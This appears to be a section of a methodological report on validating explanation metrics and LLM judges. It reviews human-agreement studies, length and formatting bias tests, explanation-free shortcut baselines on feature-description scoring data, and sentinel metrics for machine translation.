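High agreement on large margins can be useful because the user knows the margin as soon as the metric has scored both texts. A team could accept the metric's verdict when the margin is at least 10 points and ask people about the rest. It would also need to know how often people see no difference at such margins, because agreement on decisive pairs excludes those cases. High agreement on consensus pairs can't be used this way, because the team would need several human votes on a pair to know whether people agree on it.

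## What agreement studies of explanation metrics have found

In published studies, agreement between explanation metrics and people ranges from almost none to nearly perfect. Overlap metrics agree with people least. LLM judges do better, but their agreement varies widely depending on which quality they score. Agreement also depends on which explanations the researchers compared and what they asked people to judge.

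### Overlap and similarity metrics

The benchmark *e-ViL* (2021) included what was then the largest comparison of automatic metrics with human ratings of explanations. Four models answered questions about images from three datasets and explained their answers. Crowd workers answered each question themselves, then judged whether the model's explanation justified its answer. The researchers discarded ratings from anyone who got the question wrong. "Yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no" counted as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score for each of the 3,566 explanations was the average of up to three workers' ratings.

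The table shows Spearman's rank correlation with the human scores for four of the ten metrics. METEOR is an overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms.

| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X (simple questions about photos) | e-SNLI-VE (does a statement fit the image?) | VCR (commonsense questions about film scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
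| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

The highest overall correlation was 0.293. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, BERTScore would rank two randomly chosen explanations in the same order as people do about 60% of the time. METEOR would do so about 65% of the time on VQA-X, and BLEU-4 about 51% of the time on VCR.

BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr, another overlap metric, had no statistically significant relation to the human scores on VCR at a strict threshold (p < 0.001). With nearly 1,200 explanations, CIDEr's correlation of 0.093 would pass the usual 5% test, but it is too weak to be useful. *e-ViL* suggests that VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, so a good explanation can differ more from the reference. Poor references don't seem to be the reason for the weak correlations, because workers answered "no" or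 "weak no" for 12% of the VCR references but for 17% of those in e-SNLI-VE, where the correlations were higher.

Huang, Kwak and An (*Chain of Explanation*, 2023) found higher correlations between metrics and human ratings for explanations of why a tweet was hateful. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of text, reached 0.50 for informativeness and 0.41 for clarity, compared with 0.32 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. But crowd workers had agreed so little (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14) that the researchers hired three research assistants instead, then removed the explanations on which they had too much trouble reaching consensus. This left 68 of the original 100, with an alpha of 0.35. Even if all 68 were used, the 95% interval around 0.50 would run from about 0.30 to 0.66, and how well BLEURT would have done on the 32 harder cases is unknown.

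### LLM judges that rate separate qualities

Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, collected human ratings of 3,500 explanations for answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions. Five crowd workers rated each explanation on eight criteria, and the majority vote became the reference label. Ties went to the better label, which slightly favours a lenient judge. Brassard's thesis, *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (2025), uses the same data and gives the full results. The results for GPT-4o are below.

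| Criterion | Alpha, five people | Alpha, GPT-4o replacing one person | Correlation of GPT-4o with majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Overall quality | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| Well written | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.611 |
| Related to the question | 0.655 | 0.666 | 0.750 |
| Factual | 0.399 | 0.441 | 0.688 |
| New information | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.714 |
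| Unnecessary information | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.457 |
| Contrasts the answers | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.896 |
| Average | 0.570 | 0.587 | 0.715 |

The *ACORN* paper reports correlations with majority labels ranging from 0.54 to 0.93. Both ends of that range come from Mixtral, which did better than GPT-4o on unnecessary information and contrast. Across all eight criteria, GPT-4o's correlations range from 0.46 to 0.90, with a slightly higher average than Mixtral's.

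The alpha columns show how GPT-4o compares with an individual rater. Replacing a random person with GPT-4o left agreement about the same or raised it slightly on most criteria, so its ratings were within the normal range of human disagreement. The last column shows how well it could replace the whole panel, using the correlation between its ratings and the majority's. Because these correlations were well below 1, Brassard and colleagues recommend against replacing human raters completely. However, one person's ratings wouldn't correlate perfectly with the majority either, and the column has no human figure for comparison.

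In a further experiment, the researchers reduced the panel to two people and added either a third person or an LLM. The labels from three people had a correlation of 0.89 with the original five-person labels, and those from two people and an LLM had a correlation of 0.83. The two figures are not comparable because the third person, unlike the LLM, had also voted on the original labels.

The explanations came from eight collections of very different quality, with average overall ratings from 1.89 to 4.32 out of 5, which makes high correlations easier to reach. In three collections, people judged at least 95% of explanations to be contrastive, and in the other five at most 2%. By this report's own calculation from these averages, a rule based only on an explanation's collection would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the majority labels for contrast, slightly above Mixtral's 0.93. For overall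 quality, giving every explanation its collection's average rating would produce a Pearson correlation of about 0.69, not far below GPT-4o's Spearman correlation of 0.76.

GPT-4o was not given the sources, but its correlation with human judgement may still come largely from differences in quality between collections. Correlations within each collection would show whether it does.

Brassard also trained a statistical model to predict people's overall ratings from the other criteria. New information accounted for 58% of the model's feature importance and factual accuracy for 20%. A judge that matches the overall ratings may therefore be matching a preference for informative explanations, which could favour B in the museum example.

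The agreement figures also apply only to a particular prompt. When Brassard reworded or reordered the instructions without changing the criteria, GPT-3.5 changed an average of 12% of its labels and 31% of its overall ratings. For the main experiments, the researchers chose the prompting method that correlated best with the majority labels. If they used the same explanations to choose the method and to calculate the final results, the published correlations are somewhat too high.

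### Agreement by criterion

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, found similar variation in explanations of image classifications. GPT-5-thinking-mini graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, and two of three researchers independently graded each of 192 sampled explanations. The correlation between the model's grade and the researchers' average ranged from 0.23 to 0.74.

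| Criterion | Spearman's correlation | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers what the image shows | 0.741 | 0.67 |
| Easy to understand | 0.732 | 0.28 |
| Follows the format instructions | 0.729 | 0.56 |
| Distinguishes the class from the alternatives | 0.656 | 0.87 |
| Logically coherent | 0.624 | 0.56 |
| Specific | 0.607 | 0.65 |
| Concise | 0.498 | 0.20 |
| Makes no false claims about the image | 0.376 | 0.47 |
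| Counts concepts correctly | 0.234 | 0.87 |

Six of the nine criteria passed 0.60, which the paper treats as the threshold for substantial agreement. The threshold comes from Landis and Koch, but their verbal scale is for kappa and has no particular meaning for rank correlations. The paper omits agreement between the researchers because the pairs rated different mixtures of explanation types, so there is no human baseline for judging whether 0.60 is high or low for this task.

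The judge and the researchers also saw different information. The rating form showed the researchers whether each classification was correct and let them open the labelled example images, but the judge received neither. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from this difference rather than from how the judge applied the criteria.

The paper also uses a measure that counts two grades one point apart as 0.75 of a match. Conciseness had the highest agreement on this measure, 0.92, although its rank correlation was only 0.50. The judge's average grades for conciseness were mostly above 4.8, so giving every explanation a 5 would probably have matched people's grades almost as well. The 0.92 is good evidence that the judge's grades are close to people's, but weak evidence that the judge can identify the more concise of two explanations.

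Other judges also had trouble with brevity. In *ACORN*, unnecessary information was GPT-4o's weakest criterion. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), LLM judges and 12 participants rated 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful action, but much less on whether it was brief enough. The participants were never unanimous about brevity, but human disagreement doesn't fully explain the pattern. The *ACORN* raters agreed with each other about equally on unnecessary and new information, yet GPT-4o's correlation with their majority rating was 0.46 for the first and 0.71 for the second.

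### A judge of feature descriptions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what kinds of text activate a model's internal features. GPT-4.1-mini compared each new description with an existing reference description and scored their similarity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The main text reports 81.25% agreement between this judge and people.

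The figure comes from one annotator and 100 pairs. Each pair contained descriptions of two different features, along with their references, and the annotator chose the better description or a tie. The judge's preference came from its two similarity scores. The results were:

- On 64 pairs, the judge and the annotator gave the same verdict.
- On 3 pairs, they preferred opposite descriptions.
- On the remaining 33 pairs, one of them declared a tie and the other did not.

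The 81.25% includes partial credit. A difference of 0.25 points counted as 0.75 of a match, and a difference of 0.5 points counted as half a match. In a typical case, the annotator saw a tie and the judge gave scores of 1.0 and 0.75. Partial credit added 17.25 matches to the 64 exact ones, so at least 23 of the 36 mismatches must have received some.

Someone using the judge might want to know how often it picks the description that the annotator preferred. The published figures cannot answer this because the 64 exact matches include an unknown number of joint ties, $t$. Both the judge and the annotator expressed a preference on $67 - t$ pairs, and they agreed on $64 - t$ of them. Agreement on those pairs is therefore

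$$\frac{64 - t}{67 - t}.$$

This excludes pairs where the annotator had a preference but the judge declared a tie, of which there could be up to 33. If there were 33 and we count them as errors, the judge matched $64 - t$ of the annotator's $100 - t$ preferences.

| Joint ties among the 64 matches | Agreement when both had a preference | Agreement on the annotator's preferences if the judge made all 33 one-sided ties |
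|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 64% |
| 20 | 94% | 55% |
| 40 | 89% | 40% |
| 60 | 57% | 10% |

If the annotator made all 33 one-sided ties, the last column would be the same as the middle one. The partial-credit example suggests that the annotator made many of them. Joint ties were probably common too, because the judge's instructions were to choose the top grade whenever it was unsure between the top two. A three-by-three table of the verdicts would have shown how many ties of each kind there were.

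The judge contradicted the annotator outright in only 3 of 100 pairs (95% interval about 1% to 8%). The data don't show how often a second annotator would have contradicted the first.

The test also does not check whether the reference descriptions are accurate. Li and colleagues separately examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. Poor reference descriptions accounted for 43.5% of these scores, clear errors by the model that wrote the new descriptions for about 27%, features too rarely active to describe well for 18%, and mistakes by the judge for 11%. In one case, the reference mentioned technical and computational terms, while the new description correctly identified phrases that express contrast, such as "rather than". Even a judge that agreed perfectly with people about similarity could give that description a zero, because it does not resemble the reference.

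### A parsimony metric and a length rule

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, scored explanations with a formula instead of a language model. Their test gives a model some facts about a fictional world and a list of observations, and asks for hypotheses that explain them. Many sets of hypotheses may work, but the metric favours those that explain many observations with few hypotheses.

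For a set of hypotheses $H$, let $n(h)$ be the number of times the proofs of the observations use hypothesis $h$. If $H$ explains all the observations, its score is its average use per hypothesis divided by that of the reference set $H^*$:

$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h \in H^*} n(h)}.$$

Otherwise the score is zero. In the paper's example, the reference set has three hypotheses, including "All rodents are mammals", and the proofs use each one three times, an average of 3. A less economical answer has separate hypotheses for rats and squirrels, plus an unnecessary one about cats. The proofs use its five hypotheses 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2, so its score is 2/3, or 0.67.

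To validate the metric, three annotators with graduate-level STEM degrees saw 100 questions, each with three candidate hypotheses in random order. They chose the candidate that best explained the observations and was most concise. The metric scored the majority's choice highest on 79% of questions, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 86%. Random guessing would pick the majority's choice 33.3% of the time, and a rule based on length picked it 51% of the time.

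The comparison with chance shows only that the metric is related to people's choices in some way. The comparison with the length rule tests whether length alone could explain that relation. Because the instructions asked for a concise answer, a rule based only on length could match many choices regardless of whether the hypotheses explained anything, and it matched just over half. The metric's lead was 46 percentage points over chance and 28 over the length rule. Only the 28-point lead is evidence that the formula captures something besides length.

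From the two percentages, we can infer that the metric was right on at least 28 of the 49 questions (57%) that the length rule got wrong. It could have been right on all 49, but only if it failed on 21 questions that the length rule got right. Even then, the metric's lead would be statistically significant (p < 0.001). A table showing which questions each got right would establish which case is closer to the truth.

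The metric still seems to fall short of human agreement. With three options, the annotators' Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 implies that a pair of annotators chose the same hypothesis at least 83% of the time on average. The metric matched the majority 79% of the time, even though a majority is usually easier to match than an individual. The study supports using the metric to measure parsimony as the instructions defined it, but doesn't test whether people would prefer parsimonious explanations without being asked to look for conciseness.

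### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. An example is "the model would have classified this mushroom as edible if its smell had been different." Researchers usually score such explanations with formulas that measure, for instance, how many features change or how far the new input is from the original.

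In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these metrics on 85 explanations from three datasets: mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. The 167 participants each rated 12 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one overall score.

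Of the seven metrics, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It measures how much closer the changed input is to training examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The correlation would remain significant after correcting for seven tests, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.49, and it accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

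The weak overall results partly hide opposite patterns in the datasets. For mushrooms, metrics that increase with the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity levels, three metrics correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). The diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity levels, so these correlations largely cancelled out when the data were pooled. For heart disease, no correlation was significant, but with only 25 explanations the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

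Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes in the mushroom dataset and more comprehensive explanations in the obesity-level dataset. However, their rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers mean better ratings, and they don't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people preferred the opposite in each dataset, and explanations with higher trust scores received worse ratings.

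Combining the metrics helped little. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several prediction methods. On average, each method predicted the ratings of new explanations less accurately than using the average rating. In the paper's detailed example, satisfaction with heart disease explanations, the best combination accounted for 33% of the variation in ratings. That figure is probably too high because it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

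### Validations in specialist fields

Specialist explanations need expert raters, and studies often have only a few. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with one expert on 30 documents, assessing passages meant to explain predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Several LLM judges reached a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, which the paper calls fair, but these figures were unreliable, based on their bootstrap intervals. With 30 balanced yes-or-no verdicts, a kappa of 0.3 would have an interval from about −0.04 to 0.64, which includes zero, or agreement no better than chance.

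*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three human annotators and three LLM judges assess legal reasoning about cases from the same court. The LLM judges agreed with one another much more than the humans did, with an alpha of 0.41 for comprehensiveness compared with 0.09. But each judge's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. Agreement between LLM judges is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people, since the judges may share tendencies.

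Low human agreement also limits how high such a correlation can be. If we treat the alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of one annotator's score, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect measure of what the annotators have in common would then correlate at only about 0.48 with their average. The same annotators were within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time on five-point scales, so reporting only near-matches would have made their ratings look highly consistent.

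Some studies use agreement results to decide which criteria to leave to an LLM judge. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) evaluated explanations of circuits, the groups of model components that perform a task. Two annotators and two LLM judges graded the explanations, and the researchers kept the lower grade from each pair to avoid giving too much credit. Kappa between the human and LLM grades was 0.86 for identifying the task and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but only 0.48 for the soundness of the plan to test the explanation. The annotators also agreed less with each other on this last criterion, so the researchers relied on the LLM judges for the first two and used the third only in qualitative analysis.

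### What the studies report and omit

The main studies differ in how much information they give alongside the agreement figure.

| Study | Human judgements per item | Treatment of ties | Baseline or human comparison | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e-ViL* | Up to 3 | Averages the ratings | Other metrics | p-values |
| Brassard and colleagues | 5 | Better label wins a tied vote | Agreement among people | None |
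| Li and colleagues | 1 | Allows ties but doesn't count joint ties | None | None |
| Sun and Saparov | 3 | No rule for split votes or tied scores | Chance, length rule and Fleiss' kappa | None |
| Liedeker and colleagues | About 24 | Averages the ratings | Average rating, for combined metrics | p-values |
| Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues | 2 | Averages the ratings | None | None |

More raters don't make up for a small number of explanations. Liedeker and colleagues collected 2,004 sets of ratings, but their correlations are based on 85 explanations, 25 to 30 in each dataset. Brassard and colleagues had 3,500 explanations, more than enough for precise correlations, but the large differences between their sources make them hard to interpret.

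Only Sun and Saparov tested a simple rule that ignored the content of the explanation, though the other studies could easily have added one. For *e-ViL*, a length rule could have shown whether BERTScore did better than counting words. For the feature descriptions, a rule that always declared a tie would have shown how many ties the annotator had chosen.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a judge's agreement with experts in more detail, although the judge assessed proposed scientific laws, not explanations of a model. Five experts labelled the examples. On whether a law was valid, the judge's kappa with the experts' combined labels was 0.82, and kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The paper also compares the judge with each expert separately, which removes the advantage the judge gains from being compared with a combined label.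 Those kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three criteria.

It also includes tables comparing the human labels with the judge's. On the five-level score of a law's structure, the judge matched the experts' combined label exactly on only 66.7% of the 135 examples, but was within one level on 98.5%. Users can therefore expect many one-level errors on this score but very few larger ones.

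## Controlled tests of what a score responds to

Agreement with people shows that a metric's scores and human preferences move together, but not which property of an explanation moves the scores. In a controlled test, researchers change one property at a time to find out. They could do this in three ways with the museum explanation "Monday is missing from the listed opening days":

- **Change the style and keep the content.** They put "Monday" in bold, or pad the text with a repetition. The score should not rise.
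- **Damage the content and keep the style.** They replace "Monday" with "Tuesday", which makes the sentence false. The score should fall.
- **Remove the explanation, or swap in one written for another claim.** The score should fall to the level that a scorer could reach without an explanation.

These tests need few human judgements, because the researchers know in advance how the two versions differ.

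### Changing length and formatting

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the numbered lists in 23 chatbot answers without adding information. They then inserted each new list before the original, so that five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 28%. All three models are now several generations old.

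Preferring a longer answer is reasonable if it is also more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from completeness by using 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favors length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while a judge that responds to content would choose it only in the second. A further test presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type.

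The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. Zero means no overall preference.

| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

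All five judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content. Three also rewarded filler. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer but strongly preferred markdown, so a judge that passes a length test may still fail a formatting test.

Markdown may also make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the formatted pairs. On average, they chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With 30 pairs, chance could explain the gap between 57% and 73%, but not the gap between 57% and 97%.

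Soumik did not run a human comparison for length, and some readers might like the extra elaboration. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this problem by padding answers with repeated sentences, which make them strictly worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs an expanded version of each response with a compressed one, so researchers can distinguish a judge that rewards length from one that penalises brevity.

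*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compares judges' preference for longer responses with people's. People often prefer longer responses too. In Hindi, they chose the longer one as more relevant 85.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 percentage points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about two points less. On average, the judges favoured longer responses 4.7 points more than people did. A judge that showed no difference from people could still make the same errors about length as they do.

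Reward models, which developers train to score texts as people would, also differ in whether they tend to score concise or verbose solutions higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often such models scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The older DeBERTa model did so more often when the correct solution was verbose (83.7%) than when it was concise (49.5%).

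*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length effect in 21 judges, which included more recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Every judge had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench. The paper used a single comparison prompt and one fixed measure of length difference, and it cautions against generalising to other tasks. Its figures also aren't directly comparable with Soumik's because the scales differ. A team therefore can't know whether its judge favours length without testing that judge with its own prompt.

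### Damaging the content

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice errors in short explanations. GPT-4o expanded the correct answers to exam-style questions into explanations of three to five sentences. It then wrote a second version of each with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed logical step, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. This produced 2,092 pairs in which the better explanation was known. Each pair also had a polished version, with both explanations rewritten more formally, and a padded version, with the flawed explanation stretched to about twice its length.

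Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most of the measures. The researchers then looked more closely at 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. This selection makes the judges look worse than they are overall, but it shows how they differ:

| Judge | Right when the error is an invented fact | Right on both the plain and polished versions | Right on both the plain and padded versions |
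|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 73.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 36.7% | 20.4% |

A case counts in either of the last two columns only if the judge was right about the plain version, so both columns mix two abilities. Comparing the columns isolates the effect of padding. Llama was right about the plain version in at least 73.9% of cases, but right about both the plain and padded versions in only 32.2%, so padding the flawed explanation turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in at least 41.7% of cases. For GPT-4o the minimum is 16%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two figures are equal, so they don't show that padding did more harm than polishing.

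The strongest judges were worse at detecting missing qualifications than invented facts. For example, an explanation might say that the museum is closed on Mondays but leave out "except on public holidays". On a separate set of 139 difficult pairs, chosen without reference to the judges' errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 76.3%. On the 30 pairs with a missing qualification, it scored 36.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama scored 56.7% on those pairs and GPT-4o-mini 51.7%, although both were among the three weakest judges overall. Thirty pairs are too few to rank the judges on omissions, but the results suggest that overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge detects them.

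### Scoring feature descriptions without reading them

The third design tests whether a scorer needs the explanation at all. Chen applied it to two methods for scoring feature descriptions, simulation and fuzzing. In simulation, a model predicts the feature's activations from the description. In fuzzing, the model decides whether marked tokens fit the description.

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores thousands of such passages with LLM scorers' verdicts. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages where the feature is active and five where it is inactive. The software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. It marks the tokens where the feature is clearly active, which nearly always include the ninth,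 and marks other positions in the inactive passages.

A rule can exploit this without reading the description or the passage. It accepts a passage if the centre token has a mark and rejects it otherwise. The rule reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the stored LLM scorers. Suppose the rule accepts a share $q_+$ of active passages and a share $q_-$ of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is

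$$\frac{q_+ + (1 - q_-)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q_+ - q_-}{2}.$$

The rule therefore beats chance only to the extent that the centre token is marked more often in active passages than in inactive ones. If researchers gave inactive passages marks with the same distribution as those in active passages, $q_+$ and $q_-$ would be equal, and every rule that uses only the marks would score 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test such passages.

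The centre rule's score of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia stores the verdicts but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong inference would change only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions are random instead, the centre rule scores 0.880, and its lead over the LLM scorers is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). A second rule only counts the marks, so their positions don't affect it. It scores 0.969 because inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

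Other software has similar shortcuts. Newer Neuronpedia runs on another model use longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule falls to 0.552 on them. But a rule that counts marks reaches 0.981, while the LLM scorers reach 0.794. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, marks one fixed position in every inactive passage, and a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978.

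Simulation data also contains shortcuts. In OpenAI's published neuron data, the five passages with the strongest activations come first in each neuron's list. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen found this rule after examining the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages and could not have used the shortcut, so the comparison shows only that a score this high is possible without any description.

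### Whether the scorers used the shortcut

The LLM scorers on Neuronpedia could have used the marks, but the evidence that they did is weak. Chen looked for passages where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, since a scorer that relied on the rule would make the same mistakes. The first 50 features yielded only 16 such passages for each of three scorers. In 11 of them the feature was active but the centre token had no mark, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10. In the other five the feature was inactive but the centre token had a mark, and every scorer correctly rejected all five.

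These few items show no sign of the centre shortcut. It is less clear whether scorers used the number of marks. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks worked well (rank correlation about 0.3), but easily recognised features might produce the same pattern.

Chen also tested whether the shortcut changes which features score best. A commercial model called Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text, ran the simulation for 49 features on both the stored passages and new passages without the position cue. Before the analysis, Chen decided to count the shortcut as harmful if Jev's scores on the stored passages correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the new passages. The rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule's scores and 0.732 with Jev's scores on the new passages, so the shortcut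 did not meet this criterion. Jev's average score was higher on the stored passages (0.478 against 0.331), but the two sets also differed in length and in their share of inactive passages.

The preregistered test therefore did not show that the shortcut reorders features, but it could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen applied the same criterion to artificial rankings, it detected harm in every run only when the position cue made up at least 70% of the mixture that produced the scores.

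### Passages without the position cue

For the new passages, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. Each feature had about five windows containing a chosen activation and five random ones. Chen then gave the simulators either the correct description or one from a different feature, a test known as a shuffled control.

| Source of the predictions | Average correlation, 49 features |
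|---|---|
| Jev with the correct description | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the correct description | 0.194 |
| The best position for each feature, chosen using the true activations | 0.171 |
| Each window's true average activation | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a shuffled description | 0.019 |
| The best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Jev with a shuffled description | 0.013 |

The shuffled control changes only the description, so the fall from 0.331 to 0.013 shows that Jev's predictions depended on the description. The third and fourth rows are upper limits because they use the true activations, which no scorer would have. Jev beat both, while Llama was not distinguishable from the third row. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of 0.331) came from picking out the right tokens within windows, and the rest came from telling active windows apart from inactive ones.

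### Reporting a score beside the best explanation-free rule

These results lead to Chen's reporting rule. Let $f$ be the scorer and $\mathcal{G}$ a set of explanation-free rules chosen in advance. A study should report two numbers from the same items:

$$\Bigl(\text{score}(f),\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{score}(g)\Bigr).$$

If the second number is at least as high as the first, that score can be reached without an explanation, so it is no evidence that the explanation is good. The stored fuzzing runs fail this way, with a first number of 0.838 and a second of 0.979. If the first number is higher, the scorer might still have used a shortcut that nobody included in $\mathcal{G}$. The second condition therefore requires the scorer to drop to the level of the best rule when it is given a shuffled explanation. Jev meets both conditions on the new windows, allowing for small random differences.

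A scorer can pass a shuffled control and still do worse than a simple rule that ignores the description. On the stored passages, Jev kept only about 6% of its score when given a shuffled description, so the descriptions clearly affected its score there. But always predicting activity at the centre token scored higher than Jev did.

To measure how much a trained metric gains from explanations, researchers should compare it with one trained without them. Leaving the explanations blank only at test time can exaggerate the gain. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, given a description of that feature. It scored 0.526 on new features but kept only 12% of that score when the descriptions were left blank, partly because it had never seen blank descriptions during training. The same kind of model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or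 83% of the original score.

Researchers can adapt the reporting rule to pairs of free-text explanations. One baseline would ignore the explanations and always choose the system that usually wins. Another, like the baseline in the parsimony study, would choose the longer text using only word counts. Both show how often a score could match human labels without assessing what the explanations say. For a shuffled control, researchers could replace both museum explanations with ones that the same two systems wrote for other claims, which keeps each system's style but removes any connection to the museum. If a judge matched the original human labels on 75% of pairs before the swap and 70% after it, most of its success would have come from the systems' styles.

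### Sentinel metrics

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea to test the validation method itself in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. They trained three "sentinel metrics" to predict human scores of translations, but withheld information that a real metric needs. One sentinel received only the source sentence, another only a human reference translation, and the third only the translation under evaluation. The first two had to score a translation without access to it, so a sound validation method should rank them last.

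The usual method did not. The table ranks metrics for Chinese-to-English translation in the 2023 WMT competition. Metrics share a rank if the difference between them is not statistically significant. For one column, the researchers correlated metric scores with human scores over all translations at once. For the other, they calculated the correlation separately for each source sentence and averaged the results.

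| Metric | Rank, all translations together | Rank, within each source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 (last) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM, based on GPT-4 | 7 | 1 |

The source-only sentinel had learned which sentences are difficult to translate. Translations of those sentences receive lower human scores on average, so predicting difficulty produces a good correlation across sentences. But the sentinel gives every translation of the same sentence the same score, so it can't rank them. GEMBA-MQM, which was not trained on human scores, rose from seventh to first when metrics were compared only on translations of the same sentence.

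Some leading metrics, such as XCOMET-Ensemble, may use the same shortcut. Its scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). The two metrics have similar designs and training data, which probably explains part of the similarity. But XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of them as perfect or nearly perfect.

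WMT included the three sentinels in its 2024 competition, and *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses them to compare ways of validating metrics.

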